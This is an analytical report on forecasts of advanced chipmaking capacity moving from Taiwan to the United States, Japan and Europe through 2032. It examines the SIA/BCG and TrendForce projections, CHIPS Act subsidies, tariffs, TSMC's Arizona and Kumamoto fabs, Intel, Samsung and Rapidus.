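# Forecasts of advanced chipmaking moving away from Taiwan, and what they mean for Western control of the supply chain

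## Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking and the projections to 2032

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of switches, called transistors, wired into circuits. Companies make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, design chips and own fabs. Others, such as Nvidia and Apple, own no fabs and hire a foundry, which is a company or division that manufactures other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

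In 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make advanced logic chips, which are usually defined as processors made on nodes newer than 10 nanometres (nm), though some forecasters use a different cutoff. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer nodes. The numbers no longer measure any physical length, and companies have some freedom in choosing them. Since 2022, governments have paid, pressured and taxed chipmakers to get them to build elsewhere, and several forecasters have estimated how far Taiwan's share will fall by 2030 or 2032.

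### From design to packaged chip

Engineers design a chip's circuit with specialised software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), and often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. The fab then builds the circuit on the wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, machines put down a film of material, project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating and etch away the parts that the pattern leaves unprotected. Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the newest nodes need lithography that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. A packaging plant later cuts the finished wafer into chips, tests them and gives them a casing and electrical connections. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, need advanced packaging, which closely connects processor and memory chips in one unit. TSMC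 calls its version CoWoS.

No country carries out every step of chip production alone. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the industry's 2022 value by step and region. Companies headquartered in the United States had 68% of EDA software and circuit blocks and 65% of logic design. American, Japanese and European companies together supplied about nine-tenths of the manufacturing equipment. China and Taiwan had 58% of packaging capacity between them.

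Chip manufacturing began moving from North America to Japan and East Asia in the 1980s. South Korea specialised in memory chips and Taiwan in the foundry business. An advanced fab costs billions of dollars, which are hard to recover unless it runs close to full. A foundry with many customers can keep its fabs full when one customer has a bad year, and the profits help to pay for the next node. As each node cost more than the last, most chipmakers stopped competing to make the most advanced chips, and designers without fabs took their orders to TSMC. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that worldwide specialisation saves $45 billion to $125 billion a year.

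They also counted at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region held more than 65% of the world market. Such concentration becomes a chokepoint when there are so few suppliers that a government with authority over them can deny others the product. ASML's machines are the clearest example. Taiwan's fabs are another, but they are vulnerable because China claims the island, and a war or blockade could cut off everybody at once. Fabs elsewhere would reduce that danger. They might also loosen control over who gets advanced chips, and so over who can build the most capable AI, but that depends on who owns and equips them, which regional shares of capacity don't show.

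### How SIA and BCG arrived at their figures

*Emerging Resilience* is a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of the US chip industry. It first estimates capital expenditure, meaning what companies spend on buildings and equipment, for 2024 to 2032, by the company's home region and the type of process. The total for wafer fabs is about $2.3 trillion, compared with $720 billion in the ten years to 2022. The report then assigns this spending to locations, following the pattern of more than 100 announced fabs, with $716 billion (31%) going to Taiwan and $646 billion (28%) to the United States. Finally, it converts the spending into capacity, measured in wafer starts per month (the number of wafers a fab can begin processing each month), and adds the result to existing capacity.

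The third step, which converts spending into wafer capacity, has a large effect on the result. By the report's figures, the United States had 10% of all chipmaking capacity in 2022 and would grow by 203%, while the world as a whole would grow by 108%. That gives the United States about 19% of the added capacity for 28% of the spending. Taiwan, which started at 18% and would grow by 97%, gets about 16% of the added capacity for 31% of the spending. Both shares of capacity are lower than the shares of spending because nearly 70% of the spending goes to nodes below 10nm, where each wafer of capacity costs far more. A country can therefore spend heavily on the newest chips and barely change its share of total capacity.

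Varadarajan and colleagues included only announcements made by 15 March 2024. They counted fabs that use wafers at least 8 inches across, can start at least 5,000 wafers a month and are at least 50% likely to go ahead, and they excluded research fabs. The size limits exclude little modern capacity. The probability limit matters more, because it counts a fab that is 60% likely in full and leaves out one that is 40% likely. The resulting errors may roughly cancel in a region with dozens of projects, but they will not cancel in Europe, where the forecast depends on a handful, including a plant at Magdeburg in Germany that Intel has since cancelled.

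The report gives these shares for logic below 10nm. The last column is an illustration that sets world capacity in 2022 at 100 and assumes advanced capacity grows by 108%, the report's rate for all chips.

| Region | Share in 2022 | Forecast share in 2032 | Capacity in 2032 if the total grows 108% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% | 98 |
| United States | 0% | 28% | 58 |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% | 19 |
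| Europe | 0% | 6% | 12 |
| Japan | 0% | 5% | 10 |
| Mainland China | 0% | 2% | 4 |
| Others | 0% | 3% | 6 |

Taiwan's output can rise even as its share falls from 69% to 47%, provided that world capacity grows by more than 47%, because 0.69 divided by 0.47 is 1.47. At 108% growth, Taiwan's capacity would rise by about 42%, from 69 to 98 on a scale where world capacity starts at 100. The actual growth rate for advanced logic is probably higher than 108%, given where the money is going. TechSpot's *More than a quarter of advanced chip production* concludes from the projections that Korea and Taiwan would be the losers, which does not follow for Taiwan.

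If Korea's share of advanced logic capacity fell to 9%, its capacity would shrink in absolute terms unless world capacity grew to about 3.4 times its 2022 level. Such a decline would seem inconsistent with the government's plan for a $471 billion chip cluster south of Seoul, though that plan runs to 2047 and much of Korea's investment goes into memory.

Some of the rise in the American share from 0% in 2022 to 28% depends on where the "newer than 10nm" class begins. Intel was making processors in volume in the United States in 2022, on a process it called Intel 7. A Tom's Hardware article, reposted by EMEA Tribune, explained that Intel 7 was a new name for an improved 10nm process, so it apparently fell just outside the class.

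By 2032 that cutoff will also be very old. Varadarajan and colleagues themselves expected "leading-edge" to mean newer than 3nm by 2030. The table counts a wafer of 4nm chips the same as a wafer of chips two or three generations newer.

### The 8% that subsidies are supposed to have prevented

The US share of all chipmaking capacity, including old nodes and memory, is projected to rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032, a much smaller increase than in its share of advanced logic. SIA's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts this with the fall from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, and says the share would have slipped to 8% without "ambitious action".

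The 8% projection assumes that investment had continued at its earlier pace, without the CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs). The United States would then have drawn 9% of world capital expenditure instead of 28%. World capacity roughly doubles over the decade, so even with an 8% share, American capacity would grow by more than half, compared with 11% in the decade before.

The difference between 14% and 8% measures the effect of subsidies only if nothing else changed. But demand for AI chips took off, the pandemic had shown companies how much damage a chip shortage could do, and relations between the United States and China got worse. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act became law, and *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025), from the market research firm TrendForce, attributes the plan to geopolitical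 risk. One possible reply is that companies could see subsidies coming. Varadarajan and colleagues trace the Act back to 2020 and count the investment it attracted from that year. But this attributes the Arizona decision to the law without evidence that the decision depended on it.

SIA also has a stake in the estimate. Its members make up 99% of the US industry by revenue, many of them stand to receive the subsidies, and SIA uses the same summary to call for a longer tax credit that also covers chip design. This doesn't make the 8% wrong, but it makes six percentage points look more like an upper limit on what the subsidies achieved than a central estimate.

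### TrendForce's rising estimates

TrendForce, based in Taipei, has published several forecasts of regional shares over a shorter horizon. Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* reported in December 2023 that TrendForce expected the US share of advanced capacity to rise from 12% in 2023 to 17% in 2027, and Taiwan's to fall from 68% to 60%. Eleven months later, Taipei Times (2024) reported a new TrendForce forecast of 21% for the United States and 54% for Taiwan in 2027.

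Much of that jump probably comes from a change in definition. In 2023 TrendForce counted 16/14nm and newer nodes as advanced, but in 2024 it counted only 7nm and newer. The wider definition includes older production lines, some of them in China, which had 8% of the total in 2023. Excluding those lines lowers the American starting share from 12% to 9% and gives the new Arizona fabs, which all use newer nodes, more weight in the final year. For the same set of fabs, the shift away from Taiwan therefore looks smaller with a 16/14nm cut-off than with a 7nm one. Some of the jump may also reflect news between the two dates.

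TrendForce then extended its forecasts to 2030. In March 2025, just after TSMC raised its planned American spending to $165 billion, TrendForce forecast that the United States would have 22% of advanced capacity in 2030 and Taiwan 58%. The three extra fabs in TSMC's announcement were due to start production only after 2030, so they can have added little or nothing to the 22%. By December 2025 the forecast was 28% for the United States and 55% for Taiwan, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Neither publication defines which nodes count as advanced. The March forecast started from an American share of 11% in 2021, according to SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025), which is closer to the 16/14nm count than to the 7nm count.

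| Published in | Forecast date | Cut-off | Year forecast | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evertiq | December 2023 | 16/14nm | 2027 | 17% | 60% |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | May 2024 | below 10nm | 2032 | 28% | 47% |
| Taipei Times | November 2024 | 7nm | 2027 | 21% | 54% |
| TrendForce | March 2025 | not given | 2030 | 22% | 58% |
| SemiMedia | December 2025 | not given | 2030 | 28% | 55% |

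The two 28% figures, TrendForce's for 2030 and SIA and BCG's for 2032, measure different things. In TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025), the 22% is a share of advanced foundry capacity, whereas SIA and BCG included all logic fabs, even those that Intel uses for its own processors. The best comparison is between TrendForce's own two forecasts for 2030. Over nine months of 2025, the projected American share rose by six points and Taiwan's fell by three, so half of the projected American gain came from regions other than Taiwan.

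Growth rates can mislead in a similar way. SemiMedia's December article also carried forecasts from IDC, another research firm, that foundry capacity across all nodes would grow 2.8% a year in Taiwan and 8.4% a year in the United States between 2025 and 2029. But Taiwan had 46% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023 and the United States had 6%. If IDC's rates are applied to those shares, Taiwan still adds about twice as much capacity over the four years.

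TrendForce does not appear to have published a 2026 revision of its regional shares, and its December 2025 forecast leaves out some large changes. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion and four advanced fabs to its Arizona plans (DIGITIMES, *毛利率承壓仍豪擲千億美元 台積電大擴美國廠盤算為何？*, 2026). Samsung, by contrast, moved about 110,000 wafers a month of planned foundry capacity to memory, which left its fab in Taylor, Texas, as its only foundry addition up to 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *三星11萬片晶圓代工預定產能轉往DRAM 先進製程產能集中台積電態勢加劇* (2026). This lends some support to the steep Korean decline in the SIA and BCG table. Han (2026) reports in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* that SEMI, the trade body for chip equipment and materials suppliers, was by then counting nearly 89 fabs in planning or construction for 2026 to 2030. The SIA and BCG list, which had a cut-off of March 2024, included a little over 100 for a period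 nearly twice as long.

### Half of the chip market

President Donald Trump has talked of much larger shares for the United States. He told Fox Business on 1 July 2026 that the American share of the chip market might reach 50% before he left office, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026). In an interview broadcast two days later, he put the American share of chip manufacturing at 40% to 60% by the end of his term, according to CNA's *川普再提台灣 稱卸任前40%至60%晶片製造落腳美國* (2026).

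TrendForce's highest forecast for the US share of advanced capacity is 28% in 2030. To reach half by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, the United States would need about two and a half times the capacity in that forecast, assuming no extra building elsewhere. Fabs can take five years or more from plan to production, so most projects announced in 2026 will start production too late to help. The gap is wider for chips of all kinds, since SIA and BCG expected a US share of 14% in 2032. American companies already had 51% of chip design by revenue in 2022, but Trump was referring to manufacturing when he said 50%.

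Taiwan's economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 2 July that however many fabs the United States built, it would not match the 16 plants TSMC had announced for Taiwan. The English report can be read as meaning 16 fabs plus packaging plants, but TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) includes the packaging plants in the 16. The number of plants is also weak evidence about capacity, because fabs differ greatly in size.

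In January 2026, Kung had given a more useful projection, reported by DW, that capacity would split 85 to 15 between Taiwan and the United States by 2030, and 80 to 20 by 2036. Chao reported in Focus Taiwan that the 80% for 2036 referred to chips of 5nm and newer. Kung was rejecting US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's goal of having 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States.

When only Taiwan and the United States are counted, TrendForce's latest forecast for 2030 is a 66 to 34 split, and the SIA and BCG forecast for 2032 is 63 to 37. Both are far from Kung's 85 to 15. His stricter 5nm cutoff explains part of the gap, since Taiwan is strongest on the newest nodes. He may also have been counting only TSMC's fabs, not Intel's and Samsung's in the United States. And he was speaking to a domestic audience that worries about losing the industry, while Trump's wants to gain it.

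### TSMC's building programme in Taiwan

TSMC plans to build most of its new plants in Taiwan. In January 2026 Taipei Times (2026) cited sources saying that the company was considering at least ten new advanced plants on the island. In an October earnings call, transcribed in Chinese in 张's *台积电法说会*, chief executive C.C. Wei announced 13 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six plants overseas. That would put roughly 70% of the new plants in Taiwan, close to the island's share of advanced capacity in 2022.

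TSMC also introduces its newest technology in Taiwan first. It began mass production of 2nm chips there at the end of 2025 and expects to more than double its yearly 2nm capacity in 2027. Its second Arizona fab is due to start making the previous generation, 3nm chips, in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC is expanding 3nm production in Taiwan too. Wei announced a further 3nm fab in Tainan for 2028, on top of one due in the first half of 2027, and the company is converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3nm chips.

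Unlike Taiwan's share of world capacity, TSMC's market share includes the output of its fabs in every country. A new TSMC fab in Arizona therefore lowers Taiwan's share of capacity while adding to TSMC's sales. TrendForce calculated that TSMC's share among foundries that make only other companies' chips reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

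## The United States: the CHIPS Act, TSMC in Arizona and Intel

SIA and BCG's forecast of a 28% American share of advanced logic in 2032 depends mainly on TSMC, Intel and Samsung. All three won CHIPS Act money and have changed their plans since the forecast came out in 2024. TSMC has promised far more than it had then, Intel has delayed its largest new site by years, and Samsung has found the customer it lacked.

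### Grants and the tax credit

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion through September 2026 for companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Commerce Department signs a preliminary agreement with a company, examines the project, and then negotiates a final award with its own milestones. The department reimburses part of the company's spending as the company reaches each milestone. The last milestones fall in October 2033.

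By the end of January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced logic chips. Twelve more companies had preliminary agreements but still had no final award in June 2026.

The CHIPS Act passed in August 2022, but the first final award did not come until September 2024. TSMC gave uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab, and trade press reports suggested the same about Samsung's fab in Texas. The wait probably delayed some construction by about a year, although the subsidy was meant to speed it up.

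The Act's second part is a tax credit, which companies don't have to negotiate. It originally returned 25% of what a company spent on a qualifying fab and its equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. TSMC's grants cover less than 4% of its planned investment, so the credit is worth about nine times as much per dollar spent on a qualifying fab.

Only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify for the credit. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that Congress should let it expire because it has become a subsidy for data centres and AI. The argument has some merit, since demand is so strong that chipmakers would build many of these fabs without help. But they might build them in Taiwan or Korea, and the credit is meant to change where they build. It is hard to establish how often it does so.

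A 2026 working paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that American chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. This suggests that the prospect of subsidies influenced some companies before the CHIPS Act became law, though TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab even earlier.

### Shares in Intel, and tariffs

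President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that it should get rid of the CHIPS Act and that tariffs would do more to bring fabs to the United States. His administration kept the awards but tried to get better terms. Samsung's grant, for example, was almost 13% of its project's value, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that 4% or less seemed more appropriate.

TSMC and the memory maker Micron brought their grants below 4% of their planned investment by raising that investment, without giving up any grant money. This is a reason to be careful with the larger totals that companies have announced since, because a bigger pledge lowers the percentage immediately, whether or not the company ever spends the money.

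In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion that Intel had not yet received, $5.7 billion from its fab award and $3.2 billion from a defence programme, in exchange for 9.9% of the company. The deal gave the government a financial interest in Intel's success, but it also freed Intel from the construction milestones in its original award, which were the government's main means of making it build particular fabs by particular dates. The government may also buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the business.

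In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, exempting those that support the American technology industry, including its data centres. It said a broader chip tariff might follow.

In the same month, the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, a figure that overlaps with TSMC's own plans, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times once the fab is finished.

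A company whose finished fab can make 100 chips may import 150 more without paying the tariff. If it imports all 150, it makes 40% of the 250 chips in the United States. Lutnick's goal was also 40%, but of Taiwan's supply chain rather than of American sales. The exemption is worth much more under a broad tariff than under a narrow one.

A broad tariff would also raise costs for the American companies that buy these chips. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, warns that some might have to use older chips. Nvidia, Apple and AMD can't quickly replace TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so in its first years a tariff would mostly be a tax on these companies.

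### TSMC's Arizona fabs

TSMC's site in Phoenix has one fab in production and three more at different stages. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first fab was increasing output and contributing to profits. In October, chief executive Wei said that the second building was complete and that the company was installing equipment, according to 张's transcript of the earnings call. In its 2025 plans, TSMC assigned the 2nm process and its successor, A16, to the third and fourth fabs.

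| Fab | Node | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | Producing, with output rising | Under way |
| Second | 3nm | Built; equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | Probably 2028 |
| Fourth | 2nm and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | Perhaps about 2030 |

The last two production dates are estimates. The second fab needs a little under a year between the arrival of equipment and volume production. If the third fab takes as long, it would reach volume production in the second half of 2028. Arizona would then start making 2nm chips nearly three years after Taiwan, and in the same year that TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, the generation after A16.

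TSMC's first two Arizona fabs both fell behind schedule. TSMC delayed the first from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who could install chipmaking equipment. It wanted to bring specialists from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected, and the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023 that included a training programme. TSMC planned to open the second fab in 2026, delayed it to 2028, and then brought it forward to 2027 because of demand for AI chips.

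In July 2026 TSMC raised its Arizona commitment from $165 billion to $265 billion. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, gives the new total as 12 fabs and a research centre. Other counts are lower, probably because they exclude packaging plants. The $165 billion plan had six wafer fabs, two advanced packaging plants and the research centre. Four more wafer fabs make ten, or 12 with the two packaging plants. The number to compare with capacity forecasts is therefore the ten wafer fabs, one of which is producing chips.

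TSMC may also build elsewhere in the country. Wei said in October that the company had sent teams to assess sites in other states, including Texas.

Packaging in Arizona is further behind than wafer production. When Nvidia presented its first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a large plant at Peoria, near Phoenix, but it changed the site and delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Until that plant or TSMC's own packaging plants in Arizona are running at scale, most AI accelerators made from Arizona wafers will probably need to be finished in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut off their supply too.

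### What the overseas fabs cost TSMC

TSMC expects its new overseas fabs, including those in Japan, to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly two percentage points in 2026. It expects the reduction to grow to three or four points over the next several years because more American fabs will start up.

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%. At that revenue, two percentage points of margin are worth about $0.9 billion a quarter, and four points about $1.9 billion. TSMC can easily afford either amount while its margin is so high. The start of 2nm production in Taiwan lowered the margin more that quarter than the overseas fabs did.

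The two-point reduction looks small partly because the overseas fabs are still a small part of the company. It equals their share of revenue multiplied by the gap between their margin and the margin in Taiwan. If they brought in a tenth of revenue, a two-point reduction would mean that their margin was 20 points lower. They would still be profitable, which fits Chen's report on the first fab, but much less so than the same fabs in Taiwan. TSMC builds in both places during a boom, but in a slump it would have a strong financial reason to keep its Taiwanese fabs full and let the American ones run below capacity.

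### Intel's need for outside customers

Intel's difficulties began with manufacturing delays. Its 10nm process reached volume production in 2019, about three years late, and in 2020 Intel announced that the next process would be delayed by about a year. TSMC overtook it during this period. Intel had always filled its fabs with its own processors, and as it lost sales to rivals whose chips TSMC made, it had fewer chips to spread the rising cost of each new process across. In 2021 it decided to manufacture chips for other designers on a large scale.

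Such orders are hard to win because a designer has to adapt a chip to one foundry's process long before the first wafers come out, and any delay in the process also delays the product. Intel's foundry division lost about $13 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and most of its revenue came from Intel's own product divisions.

Intel responded by cutting its building plans. It cancelled its European plants, and in February 2025 it moved the opening of its first fab at New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan later slowed the work again to keep spending in line with demand, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Semiconductor Plant Construction Advances, Other Work Slows Down*. In July 2025 Intel said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers, but it was still building in June 2026. The two Ohio fabs will cost about $28 billion and open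 in 2030 and 2032, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Arizona, Ohio, Idaho Get Greatest U.S. Semiconductor Construction Investments*.

The SIA and BCG forecast predates the postponement, which matters because a fab needs many months to reach full output. One that opens in 2032 will add little to capacity that year.

Intel's manufacturing has since improved. Its 18A process, roughly comparable with TSMC's 2nm, went into production in Arizona in 2025. That October, Intel's finance chief said yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) were high enough to supply customers but too low for healthy profits. He expected them to be high enough for those profits around the end of 2026, so Intel's fourth-quarter results, due in January 2027, will be an early test of that forecast.

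Intel also announced a partnership with Nvidia in September 2025. It covers Intel processors designed to work with Nvidia's AI hardware, but does not commit Nvidia to having its own AI chips made in Intel's fabs. A large order for Intel to make those chips would be much better evidence that it can compete with TSMC.

Intel's losses in 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to its position at the end of 2026, because chip designers now have a reason to try Intel that they lacked in 2024. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, and TSMC is struggling to add capacity fast enough. Designers may also feel some political pressure to use Intel, because the US government, which sets chip tariffs, now owns part of the company. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service warn of favouritism for this reason.

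### Samsung and Terafab in Texas

Samsung announced its fab at Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. The date slipped, and the project lacked a major customer until July 2025, when Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips to be made there. A year later, according to Funderburk in *U.S. Semiconductor Projects Progress in New York, Texas & Elsewhere*, Samsung approved a second fab at Taylor, with construction to start by the end of 2026. That start date would meet the deadline for the tax credit, though Tesla's order may have mattered more to Samsung's decision.

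Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also plans his own chip factory, called Terafab. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was in talks about using the factory's capacity. He said that cooperation could take various forms but that TSMC would have to operate the plant. If the talks succeed, a project that could have produced a new American chipmaker would instead give TSMC another site. Otherwise, Musk will need to find another partner or learn to make advanced chips from scratch, which no company has done quickly.

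Crane (2026) argues in *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level* that Texas will need better infrastructure, among other things, to make the most of this investment.

### Promises and purchases

In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, But Challenges Remain* put chip investment linked to the Act at nearly $450 billion across 25 states. TSMC's commitment alone has since reached $265 billion. Both figures count planned spending, often over a decade or more. Funderburk's employer, Industrial Info Resources, tracks individual building projects, and in July 2026 its total for American semiconductor construction was a little over $133 billion.

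TSMC's budget gives an idea of how long its promise will take to fulfil. The company plans record capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion across all its sites in 2026. If a third of that went to the United States each year, spending $265 billion there would take about 13 years. Goldman Sachs expects the budget to grow to $85 billion in 2027, and a third of that each year would reduce the time to a little over nine years. In either case, TSMC would spend much of the money after 2032.

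The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that almost all the recent growth in American productive capacity has come from the industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. These industries account for about 3% of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level.

*Measuring and Projecting U.S. Investment in Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Byrne, Kurtzman and Williams (2026), examines how much companies are investing in American fabs and how much they will invest. Equipment purchases are one way to judge this, because a chipmaker can leave a finished building empty for years but rarely buys the machines, which make up most of a fab's cost, until it intends to use them.

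The trade body SEMI forecasts these purchases for fabs that use 300mm wafers, the standard size for modern chips. Its *300mm Fab Outlook* builds the forecast project by project from company filings, spending plans and production schedules, and covers 424 fabs and production lines. The forecast therefore accounts for delays only once companies disclose them.

SEMI expects American spending on 300mm chipmaking equipment to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, according to 이 (2026) in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*. World spending would rise from $149 billion to $227 billion over the same period, so the American share would grow from 12% to 18%. SEMI also expects work to begin on 20 new 300mm fabs or lines worldwide in 2026, three of them in the United States, and on 18 in 2027, four of them in the United States.

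Both shares are well below the 28% of world fab spending that SIA and BCG forecast for the United States from 2024 to 2032. If SEMI is right, the American share would have to be far above 28% after 2029 to reach that average. SIA and BCG also counted buildings, which come before the equipment and cost more in the United States than in Taiwan, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points as late as 2029. SEMI's figures cast less doubt on the forecast for advanced logic, because they include memory, and the United States could have a larger share of the equipment for the newest processors than of all equipment.

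## Japan and Europe: Kumamoto, Rapidus and the EU Chips Act

SIA and BCG forecast that Europe will have 6% of advanced logic capacity in 2032 and Japan 5%. These forecasts depend on even fewer projects than their forecast for the United States. In Japan, TSMC plans to have a fab in Kumamoto in 2028, and a new Japanese company, Rapidus, wants to make 2nm chips in Hokkaido. In Europe, Intel has a fab in Ireland and planned a site in Germany, which it later cancelled. A government without an advanced chipmaker can pay a foreign company to build locally or try to create a company of its own, and Japan is doing both.

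### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC owns 86.5% of JASM, the company that runs its Kumamoto operation on the southern island of Kyushu. Sony owns 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. Sony needs logic chips for its camera sensors and the other two need them for cars, so the minority owners are also likely customers. The Japanese government promised up to ¥476 billion for the first fab and up to ¥732 billion for the second, on condition that the fabs keep producing for at least ten years.

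The first Kumamoto fab began volume production at the end of 2024, about three years after TSMC announced it. That was quicker than in Arizona, but the fab uses much older 28/22nm and 16/12nm processes, none of which counts as advanced logic. It does move Japan toward a less noticed forecast by Varadarajan and colleagues, that the country's share of world capacity for logic between 10nm and 22nm would rise from zero to 5%.

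TSMC first planned to make 6nm and 7nm chips in its second Kumamoto fab. In February 2026, chief executive Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the fab would make 3nm chips instead. Wei said in October that the plan was on schedule for volume production in 2028, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*. TSMC began making 3nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, more than five years before the planned start in Japan.

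Switching from 6nm to 3nm makes the fab more useful but could lower Japan's share in the forecast. Both count as advanced logic, but a 3nm wafer goes through more steps and needs more machines, so a building of a given size can process fewer wafers.

### Rapidus and its 2nm process

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022. It licenses its 2nm technology from IBM, which demonstrated a 2nm chip in its research laboratory in 2021. The process uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries the current. This reduces leakage when the transistor is off. IBM gave up its own fabs in 2015, so it can teach Rapidus how to make the transistor but has no experience of mass-producing 2nm chips.

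Rapidus started its pilot line at Chitose in April 2025, and its first 2nm transistors worked that July. The company aimed to begin volume production between October 2027 and March 2028.

Producing working memory proved harder. Processors need fast built-in memory called SRAM, and an advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, usually with six closely matched transistors each. A process can therefore produce transistors that switch correctly but vary too much to make reliable memory. People familiar with the project, cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), said Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule and still had no usable cells in November. That would put it at least months behind. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) also distinguishes the working transistors from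 the missing memory.

Rapidus replied that it was keeping to its production target and that its research was confidential, according to *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three weeks later, on 3 December, it postponed part of the plan. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Nikkei report that Rapidus would still make standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, by March 2028, but probably in small numbers. Chips for AI data centres would follow in fiscal 2028 (from April 2028) or later.

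Chip designers need a foundry's process design kit, the files and rules for fitting a circuit to its manufacturing process. Rapidus expects to deliver its standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and its high-performance kit around 2028. Designing a complex chip usually takes a year or more after the kit arrives, and the fab then needs months to make the first wafers. Rapidus therefore seems unlikely to produce AI chips in volume before 2029, even without delays.

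A Rapidus spokesperson blamed the delay on customers' rising technical requirements, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). This may be true. Starting with easier chips is also normal, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also summarising Nikkei, noted that TSMC does the same. But the SRAM reports suggest that Rapidus would have had trouble making the harder chips on time whatever its customers wanted.

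### Who pays for Rapidus, and who will buy from it

The Japanese state has committed more than ¥2.35 trillion (about $15 billion) to Rapidus, nearly twice the maximum subsidy for the two Kumamoto fabs combined. Rapidus has not yet sold any chips. In June 2026 a government agency invested another ¥150 billion, raising the company's total capital to ¥424.95 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). About ¥175 billion of that total came from private companies, so the state has committed roughly 13 yen for every yen of private money.

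James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers for Rapidus in July but none that had committed to buying in volume. In October Rapidus announced partnerships with 17 companies that help customers design chips. These partnerships make it easier for customers to use Rapidus, but they are not orders for chips. Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, treated finding customers as the main unanswered question about the company.

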